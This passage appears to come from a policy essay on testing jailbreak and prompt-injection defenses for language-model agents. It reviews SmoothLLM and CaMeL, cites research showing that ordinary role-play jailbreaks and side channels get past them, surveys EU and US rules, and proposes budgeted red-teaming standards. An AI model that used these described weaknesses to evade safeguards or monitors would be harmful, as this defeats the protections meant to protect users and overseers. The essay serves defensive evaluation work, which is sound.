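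SmoothLLM takes a statistical approach. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each copy has an independent chance α of defeating the attack, the defense succeeds with probability

Σ (N choose t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the defense succeeds 99% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 15% of the time if α is 0.3. The original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k or more changes. This is more realistic, but the new bounds are based on data from two known kinds of attack, GCG and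 PAIR. The guarantee would again not cover a new attack that tolerates changes better.

An attacker can get outside what a proof covers without doing any research. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 public jailbreak prompts against six defenses on six open models in *Breaking the Assumptions*. The prompts were mostly ordinary language, such as role-play, and had not been adapted to the defenses. The number of tokens that Erase-and-Check removed had no effect on the attack success rate, because the prompts had no harmful suffix to remove. SmoothLLM's random changes increased the success rate in one case study. A monitor that tracks whole conversations missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. The proofs are still correct, but they don't apply to these attacks.

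Other guarantees cover only sampling error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) makes a fixed claim, with a confidence level, about how often a filter misses attacks drawn from the same mix as its test data. The claimed limit may no longer hold if the mix changes, and it doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

### Limiting what injected text can do

CaMeL is designed so that an injection can do little even if it fools a model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot use tools or give instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

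Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send meeting notes to the address in Anna's latest email. An injection in that email can't add a step that forwards a private message, because the program has already been written. The injection could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. The label would show that the address came from an email, and a suitable policy would block sending private notes there.

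Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No injection within its threat model succeeded. The cost was nearly three times as many tokens. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, but they also list where the protection stops:

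- CaMeL does not prevent injections that only change text, such as a misleading summary for the user.
- Its designers demonstrated two side channels, in which private information leaks through the program's behavior without passing through a checked tool call.
- The labels can be wrong from the start. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system treats it as the user's own.
- Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text, for example by adding every meeting request to a calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many requests may stop reading them.

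The last problem can make the system unusable. On the 60 tasks by Li and colleagues, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% with all four main models, but it also completed none of the tasks, because its program is fixed before the agent has seen the information it needs. CaMeL might do somewhat better with a user present, since the researchers had told agents not to ask for confirmation. Writing the program also requires knowing the format of each tool's output in advance, but this problem is easier to solve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes documenting these formats as a modest, one-time job.

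A guarantee for the full CaMeL design doesn't carry over to an imitation. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL in agents that run computer commands, and the control barely changed the attack success rate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL itself can't strongly guarantee where information flows, because it uses a restricted form of Python.

Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, protects less completely. Narisetty and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2% on a small open model, and that an attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They warn that their attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. It lowered the success rate of the data attacks described above only from 49.1% to 22.2%, because the attacker could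 often misuse an action that the rules allowed.

Where a guarantee fits the task, it is better evidence than any number of failed searches. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) adds that designs with such guarantees remain useful even if a model or person still makes some decisions, because those decisions become narrower and easier to study. A standard should accept a proof in place of a stated budget for the attacks it covers, but require authors to list the proof's assumptions and state how much research went into attacking those assumptions. For CaMeL, testers would spend time on side channels, labels and policies instead of rewording injections.

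### What existing rules ask for

None of the main existing rules requires a complete statement of the attacker's research budget. The EU's AI Act comes closest among binding laws. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify how much testing they must do.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail on how to comply. The code is voluntary, and signing it does not conclusively prove compliance. Developers may comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. However, since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules by requesting information or recalling a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the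 safety chapter the clearest account of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

One requirement in the Code resembles a budget matched to an attacker. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must draw out a model's abilities with methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers, such as computing at the time of use, tools and fine-tuning. This requirement is mainly meant to measure what a model can do, not how much time or money it takes to defeat a safeguard, and a developer could meet it without publishing a figure in hours or dollars.

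The Code also requires signatories to run lighter follow-up tests at trigger points they define, for example by time, training computation or user access. They must review their safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate, for example because a safeguard is likely to become much less effective. A cheaper or more capable attacking agent could count as such a reason, but the Code leaves that judgment to the developer.

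Signatories must also use independent external evaluators. An encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. Small companies may also comply in simpler ways.

American guidance is voluntary. In its January 2025 draft on misuse of powerful models, NIST asks developers to identify likely threat actors and test safeguards, but it doesn't set a research budget. That month its AI safety institute, now called CAISI, published an experiment on agent hijacking. New attacks written for the tested model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, and the institute advised testers to adapt their attacks and report repeated attempts. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, though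 the government intended it to contribute to an international standard for basic security.

Conference rules cover part of what a reader needs to judge a defense. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to ask authors about limitations, code and the computing resources behind their experiments. Its guidelines also cover whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computing than the reported experiments. But authors can answer all these questions about a defense without having tried to break it.

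Company frameworks mostly use qualitative standards. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. This is the right comparison, but "realistic" is undefined. An example framework from METR (2025), based largely on the EU Code, includes trigger points and safety margins, which a company could express as a multiple of the attacker's budget.

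### A possible standard for papers

The standards proposed here go beyond these rules, and their numbers are only starting points.

A conference could require any paper that claims security against attackers to include:

- code that runs the complete defense with one command, or a reason for withholding it and access for an independent tester
- the exact agent, tools and library of earlier attacks, with at least one open-weight agent
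- three separate searches of at least $500 each, and one on a control defense that others have already broken
- the result of every search, and the defense's effect on ordinary tasks

Three failed searches would show, with 95% confidence, only that another such search has at most a 63% chance of success. The test can therefore screen for weak defenses, but authors should not call a defense secure because it passes. Authors who can't afford the test could still publish if they say they tested their defense only against fixed attacks. A conference could also run the searches for accepted papers, which would help small groups and stop authors from choosing a convenient agent.

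A broken defense can still contain a useful idea, so reviewers should be able to accept the paper once the authors correct the claim. Rejecting every broken defense would reward authors for doing a poor job of searching for attacks on their own work.

### A possible standard for laboratories

A laboratory should name the category of attacker that each safeguard must resist, such as a novice with $30,000 or one of RAND's five categories, and give testers at least that attacker's resources. It should then put an expiry date on the claim. If testers had m times the attacker's budget for agents, and prices fall by a factor of f each year, the attacker can afford the same search after

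T = ln m / ln f years

Suppose the attacker has $1,000 for agents and the testers spent $3,000. If prices fall tenfold each year, the claim should expire in less than six months, and if they fall fivefold, in about eight. Spending $10,000 would extend these periods to 12 and 17 months. Testers who spend only $1,000 leave no margin. The formula assumes smooth progress and leaves out human experts, so the laboratory also needs triggers for an earlier retest.

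| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new agent breaks the control defense for less than half the previous cost | Repeat the full set of searches |
| Somebody publishes a new kind of attack | Add it to the library, try it the same week, and start new searches if it beats the older methods on the control |
| The developer changes the model or its safeguards | Rerun all known attacks before release, then start new searches |
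| An outsider breaks the system within the stated budget | Withdraw the claim, fix the weakness and test again |
| Attackers gain more access, for example through leaked weights | Withdraw the claim and write a new threat model |
| The claim expires | Repeat the searches with current agents and methods |

The first trigger takes little effort to check because testers can run each new agent on the control without involving the product. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly called for a new assessment of dangerous abilities after a fourfold increase in effective training computation or six months of improvements in methods for drawing out abilities. The triggers in the table apply the same idea to the attacker's progress.

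### A possible standard for regulators

A regulator could require independent testers to check the claims that matter most, with access to the complete system and a working copy of its safeguards. The testers should choose their own agents, keep at least one of those agents secret from the developer until the test, and receive the same payment whether or not they find a break. The developer could pay into a common fund so that it doesn't select the people who judge its product. The regulator would receive the full budget and every result, while the public version could leave out working attacks and unfixed weaknesses.

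The EU's exemption for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator would be harder to justify if the regulator kept a list of approved testers. A claim that one model is "similarly safe" to another should also require evidence about both models' safeguards, because models with similar abilities can differ greatly in how easily attackers break them.

A single minimum budget for all products would soon be outdated, and would be too high for harmless products and too low for dangerous ones. The regulator could instead require that the budget match the attackers named in the developer's safety case, and object if the developer has left out a plausible attacker. When a claim expires or fails, the developer would have to retest, restrict access or show that other protections keep the risk acceptable. Developers can't restrict access to open weights after releasing them, so they should have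 to pass this review before release.
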